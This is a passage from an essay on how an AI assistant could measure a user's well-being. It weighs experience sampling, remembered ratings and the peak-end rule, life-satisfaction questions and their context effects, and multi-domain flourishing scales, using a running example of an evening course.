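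The average was 80%, but the standard deviation between users was 17 percentage points, so a user one standard deviation below the average would get about 63%. Some of that spread is chance, since each user contributed a limited number of pairs, but a developer couldn't assume that the method worked for any particular user. The model learned to predict satisfaction with a conversation, which isn't the same as mood.

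Phone data are a less direct record of feelings than text is. *Does Your Smartphone "Know" Your Social Life?* compared phone sensing with experience sampling and day reconstruction in 320 people over two days, as ways to record meetings, calls and text messages. It did not compare them as records of mood. An evening without messages may be lonely or restful. Slow, flat speech may come from sadness, a cold or a long day. To learn what these signs mean for one user, a developer must first ask that user for mood ratings, which are needed to train and check the model. If the ratings are careless or drift over time, the model will learn to reproduce those flaws.

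Continuous recording also intrudes more on privacy. A user can ignore a prompt, and the women in the 2004 study could keep their diaries to themselves, but continuous recording gives people no similar chance to decline. A microphone also picks up people who never agreed to be recorded. Gooding and Grefenstette describe TRACE as privacy-preserving because its predictions use only distances and timings, not the words. This can reduce what a company has to store or share, but some system must still process every message to produce the embeddings. The combined model loses this privacy advantage because it reads the full transcript, but it is about 12 percentage points more accurate than TRACE alone.

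A more modest use of sensors is to decide when to ask. In the European study of 626 people, participants were more likely to answer prompts sent when an activity tracker detected a stretch of sitting or walking than prompts sent at random. Cook and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest sending prompts close to a change of activity. A phone could detect that the user has left the classroom and display one question about the class, then delete the location. The answers shouldn't be averaged directly with those from random prompts. Cobb and Gross describe a study in which people reported more pleasant feelings, on average, when events triggered the questions than when a random schedule did. The fair comparison for the class would be a question sent at the end of an ordinary evening activity.

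## The case for how a person remembers an experience

Collecting data through prompts, diaries or sensors takes effort. Remembered utility, a person's overall rating of a past episode, can be measured with one question after the episode ends: "Overall, how was it?" The user taking the evening course could answer in five seconds and would not need to look at a phone in class.

There are reasons to measure remembered utility besides convenience, which wouldn't count for much if people's answers were only a poor summary of how the moments felt. Kahneman and Riis point out that nearly all the moments of a life vanish as soon as they are over, whereas the memory of an episode can please or trouble someone for decades. People also use their memories to make choices. Someone deciding whether to take another course would normally start from how they remember the last one. Kahneman and colleagues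 argue in *Back to Bentham?* that remembered utility is the only utility people can learn from experience to maximize. The question "How was it?" also lets people take account of things that a mood rating may leave out, such as what they learned or whom they met.

### Peaks, endings and length

Psychologists have compared people's overall ratings of an episode with their moment-to-moment ratings, and they describe the results with two ideas. According to the peak-end rule, the overall rating is close to the average of how the person felt at the most intense moment and at the end. Duration neglect means that the episode's length has little or no effect of its own on the rating.

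Suppose a person rates pain from 0 to 10. Episode A is 60 seconds of pain at 8. Episode B is the same 60 seconds followed by 30 seconds at 5.

| | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (rating × seconds) | 480 | 480 + 150 = 630 |
| Average pain | 8 | 7 |
| Worst moment | 8 | 8 |
| Final moment | 8 | 5 |
| Peak-end average | 8 | 6.5 |

Episode B contains all the pain of episode A and 150 units more, yet the peak-end rule predicts that people will remember B as milder. That ranking violates temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding painful moments to an episode makes it worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) consider this principle as binding as a rule of logic.

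Average pain also falls, from 8 to 7, so someone who judged the episodes by their average would prefer B too. A preference for B therefore shows that people neglect duration, but not that they follow the peak-end rule.

### Cold water

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, gave 32 male students almost exactly this pair of episodes. In the short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with his other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water by about one degree. The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial. In a replication without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 students chose it.

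The preference depended on whether the extra half-minute brought relief. For 21 students, discomfort dropped by at least 2 points on a 14-point scale, and 17 of them chose the long trial. Their average rating fell from 8.5 to 4.4, so the ending was still unpleasant. Of the 11 who felt little or no relief, only 5 chose the long trial.

Seventeen of the 32 students correctly reported that the long trial had lasted longer, but the students' choices correlated only weakly with their judgments of length (0.16), compared with 0.80 for their judgments of overall discomfort. Practice may not change such choices much. Kahneman and colleagues' *Back to Bentham?* describes a later experiment in which people preferred ten seconds of an unpleasant noise plus four quieter seconds to the ten seconds alone, and kept choosing this way over ten decisions.

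### Colonoscopy

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) asked 154 colonoscopy patients to report their pain every minute during the procedure and to rate their total pain afterwards. The peak-end average correlated at 0.67 with the later rating, while duration correlated at only 0.03, even though some procedures took several times as long as others. The doctors' opinions on whether a patient should have had more anesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had lasted.

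These patients differed in many ways besides how their procedures ended, so the study couldn't show that a better ending causes a better memory. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this in a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but usually less so than what had come before.

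| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Later rating of total discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Had another colonoscopy in the following years | 48% | 53% |

The peak-end averages are 5.3 for the usual procedure and 4.85 for the extended one. This 0.45-point gap is close to the 0.5-point gap in the later ratings. The patients had rated their "total discomfort", and by that standard those who had the extended procedure gave its ending too much weight.

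The trial's main aim was to test whether a milder memory would bring more patients back, but its evidence on this is weak. Chance could easily explain the difference between return rates of 48% and 53%. After the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 96%. The adjustment was reasonable, because the usual-procedure group happened to have more patients with medical reasons to return. But the effect appears only after adjustment and the interval is wide, so the effect may be very small.

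### How far the peak-end rule holds

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. The correlation between the peak-end score and people's later evaluations was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). Peak-end scores predicted evaluations better than the first moment or the least intense one did, and the effect of duration was close to zero. But the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak-end score.

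In the colonoscopy trial, average pain also correlated more strongly with the later rating (0.56) than worst pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did, although worst and final pain combined might have correlated more strongly still. The popular version of the finding, that people remember only the high point and the ending, is therefore too strong. A remembered rating is a fair guide to an experience's average intensity but a very poor one to how much of it there was. Even for intensity, a correlation of 0.58 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in ratings unexplained.

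The peak-end effect also varies with the kind of experience and the question. Mah and Bernstein (2019) found that the peak-end rule has little or no effect on judgments of small, simple, positive experiences. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) compared 131,575 momentary reports from the everyday lives of 1,889 people with the same people's later judgments of their well-being over the period. Peaks and endings had a disproportionate influence on the later judgments, but its strength depended on whether the later question was global or specific, and on whether a "peak" meant a moment, a day or a week.

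An assistant could therefore reduce the neglect of duration by asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, as Kahneman and colleagues suggest in *Back to Bentham?* For the two episodes of pain, accurate answers would be 60 seconds at 8 and 90 seconds at 7, and multiplying duration by average gives the correct totals of 480 and 630. This method requires one more question, and the person still has to recall the average correctly.

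### Spring break

Most of what a user would ask an assistant about is unlike brief pain in a laboratory or hospital. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) followed 41 students through vacations averaging eight days. Two weeks beforehand, the students predicted how they would feel. During the trip, handheld computers prompted them seven times a day to report how they felt. Four weeks after the break, they rated the trip from memory, and about a week later they said how willing they would be to take the same vacation again.

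Students who had enjoyed the trip more at the time also tended to remember it as more enjoyable. But their memory of the trip predicted their wish to repeat it, and once the researchers took memory into account, neither the students' earlier expectations nor their feelings during the trip improved the prediction. This is more impressive because the measure of feelings during the trip averaged dozens of answers per student and was far more reliable than the measure of memory.

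Students also remembered more positive and more negative feeling than they had reported during their vacations, perhaps because they forgot the many neutral hours. What they had expected beforehand influenced their memories even after accounting for what they felt on the trip. An assistant that praised a course before the user enrolled might therefore raise the user's later rating of it without improving the sessions.

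The study had a small sample of 41 students, and it recorded a stated wish, not an actual booking. The students also gave their remembered ratings only a week before stating the wish, so their mood or opinion at the time could have affected both answers.

A larger difficulty is that the result, even if it were certain, would show only that remembered utility predicts decision utility well. That helps forecast what a user will choose, but it may not show that the choice is good for the user. The students in the cold-water experiment also wanted to repeat the trial they remembered more favorably. Someone who doubts that this choice was good for the students has the same reason to doubt a choice of vacation that departs from how the days actually felt.

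### Kahneman's change of mind

In 1993, Kahneman and colleagues called the choice of the long cold-water trial a mistake. No student mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubted that the students who chose the long trial would have kept their hands in the water after the first minute if someone had offered them a dry towel. Kahneman and colleagues add in *Back to Bentham?* that people who compare descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always choose the short one. On this view, a remembered rating is evidence about past feelings and is wrong to the extent that it departs from them.

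Kahneman gave memory a larger role after he and Riis stopped treating satisfaction as a flawed measure of momentary happiness. In his 2018 interview, he connected the satisfaction people want with what they remember and the story they tell about themselves. If he is right, a good memory is part of what people want from their lives, as well as evidence that something went well.

This gives remembered utility only limited support. People who care about their life stories care about marriages, careers and children, and rarely about something as brief as half a minute in cold water. Kahneman's later view is therefore compatible with calling the choice of the long trial a mistake. Being satisfied with one's life is also different from rating each episode in it as good. For example, a person may remember a year of military service as dreadful and still be glad to have done it.

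People also neglect duration when they judge whole lives. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people to rate descriptions of lives. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one that continued for some additional, mildly pleasant years. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it included extra years that were bad but less bad than before. The first judgment is hard to accept as advice to a living person, because it implies that some pleasant years ahead would make their life worse. Dying earlier would deprive them of those years, even if it made their life a better story.

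### More pain for a better memory

An assistant that aimed only at remembered utility would recommend the long cold-water trial and the extended colonoscopy. In *More pain or less?*, the philosopher John Broome (1996) asks whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain when the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad.

One reply is that the memory has value too, which a hedonist can accept because people also feel something while remembering. In the example above, the extra 30 seconds added 150 units of pain. If the milder memory makes thinking about the episode 1 point less unpleasant, 150 seconds of thinking about it would offset the added pain. A patient who dreads the next examination could easily spend that long, but a student who put a hand in cold water for ten dollars probably won't.

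The reply therefore depends on how often people look back. An article from the Association for Psychological Science cites research on vacations which concluded that people may travel partly because they enjoy the anticipation and the memories for longer than the trip itself. But *Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017) found that people systematically overestimate how much they will think back on their experiences, because they focus on how much they would like to and fail to consider how rarely the memory will come to mind. An assistant should therefore be cautious when a user justifies a miserable trip by the memories it will provide. A few months later, the assistant could ask how often the user has thought about the trip.

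A milder memory can also do good by changing what a person does next. A patient who remembers less pain may return for an examination that finds a cancer early, which would be well worth a few minutes of discomfort. This is a good argument wherever memory does change behavior, but the colonoscopy trial provides only weak evidence that it does.

Someone who shares Kahneman's later view could go further and say that a past you are glad to look back on is worth having even if you rarely think about it. But when the experience is brief pain, Kahneman and colleagues expect that hardly any patients would agree in advance to more of it just to improve a memory. They also expect that most patients who had been through both versions would choose the longer one again. Wirtz and colleagues report that participants still preferred the long cold-water trial after researchers had explained the difference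 to them. So the same person may give opposite answers before and after the experience, and the experiments can't show which answer should count.

When an episode contains only pain and leads to nothing else, total pain seems a better guide than memory, since the only reason to favor the longer version is a remembered impression that leaves out its length. The case for memory is much stronger when an experience has a purpose. A low mood during a difficult class and a high rating afterwards may both be accurate, because the later rating can include what the person gained from the class.

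### The verdict on the evening course

The user's rating of 8 out of 10 favors a second course, but how much weight it deserves depends on why the user gave it. The user may have judged that learning something difficult was worth 40 gloomy evenings, which would be a good reason to enroll again. Or the rating may come from one excellent session and a cheerful final class. If the best moment was a 9 and the last class a 7, the peak-end average would be 8 however dull the other evenings were. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right, because most of them used short episodes in which people were passive and their feelings were either all pleasant or all unpleasant. The course took 80 hours of work and probably had moments of both kinds.

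The rating is least useful for deciding how long the next course should be. Duration neglect suggests that the user would still have given about an 8 to a 20-session version with the same best evening and last class, even though the loss in mood during sessions would have been 80 point-hours instead of 160. An assistant could reasonably take the 8 as a sign that the user would be willing to enroll again. Before recommending another 40 sessions, it should remind the user how many sessions there were and ask what made the course worth an 8 and how a typical session felt.

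## The case for asking how satisfied a person is with life

Where a remembered rating covers one episode, life satisfaction covers a whole life, and researchers commonly ask about it in three ways.

The shortest measure of life satisfaction is a single question answered from 0 to 10. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* gives the wording used in a large German household survey, "All in all, how satisfied are you with your life at the moment?", where 0 means completely dissatisfied and 10 means completely satisfied. *Materialism, affective states, and life satisfaction* quotes the European Social Survey's version, which asks about life "as a whole nowadays".

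On the Cantril ladder, people also rate their lives from 0 to 10, but 0 is the worst possible life "for you" and 10 is the best. Angus Deaton (2012), in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, suggests this may be a purer question because it avoids the word "satisfied", which can prompt people to report how they feel at the time.

The psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues developed the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which has five statements, such as "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life". The person rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score is either the total, from 5 to 35, or the average. A user who answers 6, 5, 6, 6 and 4 has a total of 27 and an average of 5.4, almost exactly the mean among the older adults in *Routineness of Social Interactions Is Associated With Higher Affective Well-Being*.

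### The person sets the standard

Diener used the term "subjective well-being" to stress that people assess their own lives, instead of leaving it to experts. The philosopher L. W. Sumner went further and classified hedonism as an objective theory, because it judges everyone's life by pleasure and pain whether or not they accept that standard. In *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack uses this argument to defend life satisfaction, which imposes no such standard. Schimmack thinks that if someone is more satisfied than their moods would predict, researchers shouldn't dismiss the difference as error, since it may reflect what that person cares about.

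Letting the user set the standard also means that the developer doesn't have to decide how much each part of well-being counts. A user who answers the life-satisfaction question decides how the evening course's gain in purpose compares with its harm to relationships, and can include things that no questionnaire lists. Two users can weigh friendship and learning differently.

Evidence also suggests that the answers reflect something more lasting than mood. Deaton analyzed a Gallup telephone poll of 1,000 Americans a day from 2008 to 2010. People reported better moods on weekends, but the average ladder score was almost the same every day of the week. Deaton also notes that, across countries, very poor people often report having been happy the day before but place their lives low on the ladder.

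Schimmack once treated life satisfaction as the ultimate measure of well-being but now argues that no single concept of well-being is definitive. An assistant serving one person still has a strong reason to ask about life satisfaction, because if the user's own judgment of their life is what matters, asking is the obvious way to learn it.

### How people arrive at an answer

All this assumes that people answer by consulting their standards and weighing up their lives. Schwarz and Strack (1999) argue in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* that people can't review a whole life in a few seconds, so they usually stop searching once enough has come to mind to give an answer. Some things come to mind because the person thinks about them constantly, such as a divorce in progress, and others only because something has just brought them up.

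The events a person has just recalled can raise or lower their answer. In one experiment that Schwarz and Strack describe, people wrote down three events from their lives and then rated their happiness and satisfaction on an 11-point scale. Those who recalled good recent events averaged 8.9, and those who recalled bad recent events averaged 7.1. For events at least five years old, the pattern reversed, and the averages were 7.5 after good events and 8.5 after bad ones. Schwarz and Strack argue that people count a recent event as part of their present life but use a distant event as a standard to compare their present life with.

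The order of questions had similarly large effects. Ratings of life and marriage correlated at 0.32 when people rated their life first and at 0.67 when they rated their marriage first, apparently because the marriage was then on their minds. Asking about work and leisure as well as marriage reduced the correlation to 0.46. Introducing the marriage and life questions together as two questions about well-being reduced it to 0.18. People in conversation try not to repeat themselves, so these respondents seem to have understood the second question as "Aside from your marriage, how is the rest of your life?"

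That result should worry anyone building a chatbot, because a life satisfaction score alone doesn't show how an earlier conversation affected the answer. A user who has just spent half an hour discussing their marriage with an assistant might rate their life mostly by their marriage, or might leave the marriage out because they have already covered it.

Schwarz and Strack also argue that people use their current mood as a shortcut for judging their lives. People reported higher life satisfaction after they found a dime on a copy machine, sat in a pleasant room or saw Germany's soccer team win. In the most famous demonstration, Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. Average life satisfaction was 6.57 out of 10 in the sun and 4.86 in the rain. The gap disappeared when the interviewer first casually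 asked about the weather, although the question didn't change people's moods. Apparently, once people connected their gloom to the weather, they stopped treating it as evidence about their lives.

### What larger studies found

Most of the later evidence indicates that these effects are not typical. If they were, life satisfaction would be nearly useless as a measure of one person's well-being, because a rainy afternoon would affect the person's answer more than most of what an assistant could do.

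*The effect of mood on judgments of subjective well-being* (Yap, Wortman and colleagues, 2016) reports nine studies that repeated the mood experiments, some exactly and some with changes. The studies had between 118 and 401 participants each, 2,046 in all. Most found no significant effect of mood on happiness or life satisfaction, and the significant effects were much smaller than the original ones.

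The estimated weather effect has shrunk even more. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012), in *Subjective Well-Being*, matched answers in an Australian survey to the weather at the time and place of each interview. The survey interviewed the same people repeatedly, so the researchers could compare each person's answers across interviews. One standard deviation more sunshine raised life satisfaction by 0.012 points. The difference in life satisfaction between the best and worst combinations of sun, wind and air pressure in the data was only 0.32 points, less than a fifth of the 1983 gap.

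Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, rejects the explanation that the 1983 study found an effect because it picked days when the weather could affect mood more than usual, such as the first sunny day of spring. In the original data, the rainy days produced the effect, and they came several days into a rainy spell, so they were much like the days before them. Simonsohn also cites a study by Lucas and Lawless of about a million Americans, which found no effect of weather on life satisfaction, even on unseasonably sunny or cloudy days. This seems to settle the question about weather. As Simonsohn acknowledges, it doesn't show that people never consult their moods, because ordinary weather hardly changes mood. The experiments by Yap and colleagues are better evidence on that point.

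The evidence that question order affects life satisfaction ratings is more mixed. Schimmack reports on his blog, Replication Index, that other researchers found much weaker order effects than Schwarz and Strack had, often too weak to distinguish from chance. He cites his 2005 meta-analysis with Oishi. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* used data in which people rated their lives more than once during a single interview. The topics discussed between ratings had only small effects on the later rating.

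These results fit better with the idea that people have a rough view of how their lives are going and mostly report that view. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* considers this model along with two others, in which people add up the parts of their lives or rely on whatever comes to mind. It concludes that people have fairly stable ideas of how happy they are.

### The exception: asking about politics first

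The largest order effect in Deaton's data arose by accident when Gallup put its political questions immediately before the ladder question during the 2008 election season. Ladder scores then jumped on dates when little had changed except the questionnaire. In January 2009, Gallup began dropping the political questions for a random half of respondents. Those who still got them placed themselves about 0.6 rungs lower than the other half, a gap as large as the fall in the average over all of 2008, the year of the financial crash.

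This is very strong evidence, because the split was random and Gallup was interviewing 1,000 people a day. From April, Gallup put another question in between: "Now thinking about your personal life, are you satisfied with your personal life today?" The difference then fell to less than 0.1.

The table compares these artifacts with the effects of real events. The figures for events come from Feddersen and colleagues, who followed the same people over time.

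| What differed | Difference in life satisfaction or ladder score |
|---|---|
| Rainy instead of sunny day, 1983 study | −1.71 |
| Political questions immediately before the ladder | −0.6 |
| Worst instead of best weather, Australian survey | −0.32 |
| One standard deviation less sunshine, Australian survey | −0.012 |
| Severe disability | −0.46 |
| Separated from a partner instead of single | −0.40 |
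| Unemployed instead of employed | −0.20 |

The questions and scales differ slightly, so the comparison is rough. Deaton, who compared different people, found a larger effect of unemployment, so by his estimate the political questions had slightly less effect than losing a job. The 1983 figure is far too large to believe on either estimate. Ordinary variation in mood, weather and earlier questions probably moves the average answer by a few tenths of a point at most, but asking about an upsetting topic immediately beforehand can shift answers as much as a serious misfortune does.

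### When the assistant picks the moment

National surveys can average most of these errors away, but an assistant has only one respondent, and an effect that is small on average can be large for a particular person. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that a question about the country's direction lowered people's ladder scores only if they disapproved of it. Suppose 60% of people disapprove and the average drop is 0.6 points. Those who disapprove then drop by one point, and the other 40% are unaffected. A question about President Obama's performance had the opposite effect on African Americans, raising their scores.

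Asking one user many times would reduce these errors if the moments were random, but an assistant chooses when to ask. Suppose it first asks when the user arrives upset about work, and then always asks at the end of a conversation that went well. Part of any improvement in the ratings will come from the timing, and collecting more ratings won't remove that effect, because every later rating has the same bias. Schwarz and Strack make the same point about surveys, where the news affects a few respondents but the order of the questions affects nearly all of them in the same way.

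The remedy takes fairly little effort. The assistant could fix the dates in advance, ask before the conversation turns to anything else, and open with a sentence that, like Gallup's, directs attention to the user's own life. It shouldn't rely on a few minutes of small talk after a painful subject, because Gallup's political questions still lowered people's reported satisfaction with their standard of living when about 16 other questions, mostly on health, came in between. Repetition may also help, since Feddersen and colleagues found that the weather affected people's answers less as they gained experience with the survey.

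### Satisfied compared with what?

The philosopher Daniel Haybron raises an objection that asking at a better time wouldn't resolve. Being satisfied with a life means regarding it as good enough, and a person's values may not determine what counts as good enough. A nurse might have steady work she likes, a failed marriage and a bad knee. She knows what she cares about and how well she has done at it. She is fortunate compared with her patients but has fallen short of what she hoped for at 20. Both comparisons are accurate, and her values don't determine which one she should use to rate her satisfaction.

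Haybron adds that ethical ideals properly influence the choice. Someone who prizes gratitude may be satisfied with a life that an ambitious person with the same priorities would find disappointing. The nurse's score could therefore rise from 5 to 8 because she had decided to complain less, even though her work, love life and knee had not changed.

Some of Schwarz and Strack's evidence suggests that the comparison is easy to shift. People filling in a questionnaire reported higher well-being when a disabled person was in the room, presumably because they compared themselves with that person. The finding comes from the same line of research as the weather study, so the size of the effect is somewhat doubtful.

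A defender of life satisfaction can reply that choosing the standard is part of judging one's own life. If the nurse chooses to rate her life by what she is grateful for, a developer shouldn't correct her. I think this answers the objection that her 8 is a mistake, but it doesn't make the 8 a good measure of how well things are going by her own priorities, which is what the assistant was meant to measure.

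A better reply is that an assistant mostly needs to know how a person's satisfaction changes, and an arbitrary standard does little harm to that comparison if it stays the same. If the nurse compares herself with her patients in both September and June, a fall from 8 to 6 is meaningful even though another standard could have made her first answer a 5. People's standards often move as their circumstances change, but that is a separate problem. The ladder also helps a little by replacing "good enough" with the best and worst lives possible for the person, although the nurse still has to decide whether her best possible life includes the career she gave up at 25.

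The assistant could instead tell the user whom to compare themselves with. *Context Effects in Survey Ratings of Health, Symptoms, and Satisfaction* describes an experiment with 1,471 adults in which some versions of the questionnaire asked people to compare themselves with others in the US or with 20-year-olds. Specifying the comparison makes the answer less arbitrary, but it removes the main reason to ask about life satisfaction, which is that the user sets the standard.

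### Why the evening course leaves no trace

The user in the invented example rated their life 7 both before and after the course. One should expect this even if the course did some good. Becoming unemployed lowered the average answer in the Australian survey by only 0.2 points, and 80 hours of classes would normally matter less than a job.

Whole-number answers make small changes even harder to see. If the user's satisfaction rose from 6.7 to 7.1, both answers would round to 7. If a course raises everyone's satisfaction by 0.2 points and people start out evenly spread between whole numbers, about one person in five will report a full point more and the rest will report no change. The average reported change will be accurate even though each person's reported change is wrong. The five-item scale reduces this rounding problem because it has 31 possible totals instead of 11 answers. But its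 statement about having gotten the important things in life covers decades, so one course may not change how strongly a person agrees with it.

The broad question can also miss a lasting improvement in one part of life. Replication Index's *Subjective Wellbeing* summarizes research on people who moved to better homes. They became more satisfied with their housing, and this could last, but their satisfaction with life as a whole often changed little. They may have stopped noticing their homes and given them too little weight when judging their lives, or they may have judged correctly that housing isn't very important to them. The score can't distinguish these possibilities, and an assistant that defers to the user's own standard has to take the second seriously.

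If a user rates their life satisfaction at 7 both before and after an evening course, an assistant has no reason to recommend another course or advise against one. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem. If the course leads to a better job in two years, the rating may rise to 8, but by then the user may also have moved, fallen in love or recovered from an illness, and the assistant can't tell from the rating which of these made the difference. Life satisfaction is more useful as an occasional check on whether the user's life is going badly than as a measure of whether a particular piece of advice helped. A fall from 7 to 4 over a year would be a good reason to ask what has happened.

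## The case for scoring several parts of a good life

The evening course left the user's life satisfaction at 7, but on a flourishing scale the purpose score rose from 5 to 8 and the relationships score fell from 7 to 5. Some researchers prefer such scales because the separate scores show changes like these, and because they doubt that any one feeling or judgment covers everything that makes a life go well.

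### What a single number leaves out

A person may be satisfied with life and yet be utterly depraved, have no meaningful relationships or depend entirely on narcotics. VanderWeele (2017), in *On the promotion of human flourishing*, uses these cases to argue that flourishing is broader than satisfaction. The depraved person is the least convincing case, because being immoral is different from being badly off.

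VanderWeele thinks life satisfaction may summarize a person's psychological state better than many longer scales do, because it lets people set their own weights. But he objects that flourishing also includes physical health and good character.

People's choices also suggest that they want more than life satisfaction. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (*What Do People Want?*, 2025) asked 896 online respondents to choose between small improvements in 126 aspects of life. One extra point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 100, was worth about twice as much as a point of the average aspect. Points for family well-being, financial security and health were typically worth 5 to 20 times the average. If people valued these things only because they made life more satisfying, a point of satisfaction should have been worth the most.

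"Your children's health" had the highest value, 67 times the average. Parents who choose it may be putting their children's good ahead of their own, so this value is doubtful evidence about the parents' well-being. The high values for financial security and people's own health don't raise this problem.

Another argument for a list is that people who disagree about the nature of well-being can often agree on what the list should include. A hedonist values friendship for the pleasure it brings, a desire theorist because most people want friends, and an objective-list theorist for its own sake. All three would want an assistant to notice that a user's friendships were failing. VanderWeele relies on such agreement when he picks domains that nearly everyone desires and that people generally seek as ends in themselves. But the three theorists don't agree on how much each domain counts, since a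 hedonist sees no value in a friendship that no longer gives or leads to any pleasure.

### Four questionnaires

| Questionnaire | Parts of life | Questions | Sample wording | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VanderWeele's measure | Happiness and life satisfaction, health, purpose, character, relationships, and optionally finances | 10, or 12 with finances | "I understand my purpose in life" | "These days" or in general |
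| PERMA Profiler | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning, accomplishment | 15, plus 8 on health, loneliness, negative emotion and overall happiness | "How often do you become absorbed in what you are doing?" | In general |
| Ryff's scales | Autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings, personal growth, relationships, purpose, self-acceptance | 18 to 120, depending on the version | "I feel I am in charge of the situation in which I live" | In general |
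| Warwick-Edinburgh scale | Feeling good and functioning well, combined in one total | 14, or 7 in the short version | "I've been feeling optimistic about the future" | The past two weeks |

The Warwick-Edinburgh scale produces only a total score, so it wouldn't show that a user had gained purpose but lost touch with friends. Its advantage is that it covers the past two weeks, which suits a regular check-in, and researchers have studied how well the total detects change. Questions about life "in general" may miss a recent change because they lead people to think about a much longer period.

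These questionnaires also differ in how much they depend on a person's opinion of themselves. Margolis and colleagues note that some theorists consider Ryff's questions too focused on moods and self-satisfaction, and would prefer questions about what a person has attained. VanderWeele's character questions, which he wrote because he found essentially no short, general questions about virtue, have a related weakness. A user who gives a 10 to "I always act to promote good in all circumstances" may be exceptionally virtuous or may lack self-knowledge. An honest conversation about their failings could lower the score while improving their character.

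### What the Global Flourishing Study adds

The Global Flourishing Study is the largest test of VanderWeele's approach. It is surveying more than 200,000 people in 22 countries every year from 2022 to 2027, according to Open Forum's *The golden years*. Deseret News (2025) reported that Indonesia had the highest overall score in the first results, from April 2025, followed by Mexico and the Philippines. Members of the research team write in Christianity Today that richer countries often scored lower on the average of the 12 questions.

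The study shows that researchers can use a short flourishing questionnaire in very different societies, and its results are a good reason not to treat income as a proxy for everything else. It doesn't show that 12 questions can track one user, whose answers are less precise than a national average. A yearly survey could also easily miss the effects of a 40-session course.

*The psychometric network of individual flourishing* (Zambelli, Tse and colleagues, 2025) examined how the domains are linked by comparing different people at a single time, so the links may not hold within one person's life. To validate the questionnaire for tracking individuals, researchers would have to question the same people often and check changes in their scores against other evidence about their lives.

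### Equal weights

With equal weights, the evening course raises the average of the purpose and relationships scores from (5 + 7)/2 = 6 to (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5. If relationships count double, the average falls from (5 + 2 × 7)/3 = 6.33 to (8 + 2 × 5)/3 = 6. An assistant trained to raise the average would therefore favor or oppose the course depending on the weights.

VanderWeele adds up the scores because he sees no clear way of weighting the domains. He admits that this isn't entirely adequate, since money may matter more to someone below the poverty line than to someone well above it. But equal weights require no further questions, and a developer can't adjust them to get a preferred result.

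The drawback is that whoever writes the list also sets the weights, by deciding what counts as a separate part of life. If the questionnaire scored friends and family separately and both fell by 2 points, the evening course would lower the total instead of raising it. The user's life would be the same, but relationships would count twice.

### Weights from stated trade-offs

Economists can weight the goods people buy by their prices, but friendship and purpose have no market price. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, propose estimating the weights from people's choices in hypothetical trade-offs. In the 2025 version, respondents first rated each aspect of their lives from 0 to 100. They then chose, for example, between raising one aspect by 4 points and another by 5. The model assumes that, apart from random error, a person chooses aspect A over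 aspect B when

*M*(A) × Δ(A) > *M*(B) × Δ(B),

where Δ is the size of the improvement and *M* is the aspect's marginal utility, the value to that person of one more point. The marginal utilities then serve as weights.

Suppose the evening-course user would choose 3 more points for relationships over 4 more for purpose, but 4 more for purpose over 2 more for relationships. A point for relationships is then worth between 1.33 and 2 points for purpose. The course breaks even at 1.5, so the assistant needs one more answer. It could ask whether the user would prefer 3 points for purpose or 2 for relationships, but that is nearly the same as asking whether the course was worth it. For a single decision, the assistant might as well ask that directly. Estimating weights is more useful if the assistant can apply them to many later decisions.

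The main drawback is the number of questions needed to weight the parts. Benjamin and colleagues' 2025 estimates used 574,282 choices, or about 640 per respondent. An assistant that scored six parts of life would have only 15 pairs to compare, but it would need to ask about each pair more than once. Borrowing weights from similar people wouldn't help much, because Benjamin and colleagues found far greater differences within demographic groups than between them.

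People may also give answers that make them look good. Respondents put status near the bottom, and how socially desirable each aspect seemed explained about 15% of the variation in the estimated weights. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their 2012 paper but still consider people's stated preferences a better guide than expert opinion.

The weights are also reliable only for small changes. As the user sees less of their friends, each further loss may matter more, so weights from before the course can become outdated. The old weights can still show that the user is worse off if an extra point of one part of life is worth more to them the less they have of it relative to another. If relationships counted double before the course, the weighted average fell, and the user is worse off as far as these two parts of life are concerned. If the two counted equally, the average rose,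 but the user might be better or worse off, because friendships may have come to matter more as they declined. Asking for the weights again can sometimes settle this. For example, if the user still weights the two equally after the course, the course left them better off.

### Letting the person choose the areas and the weights

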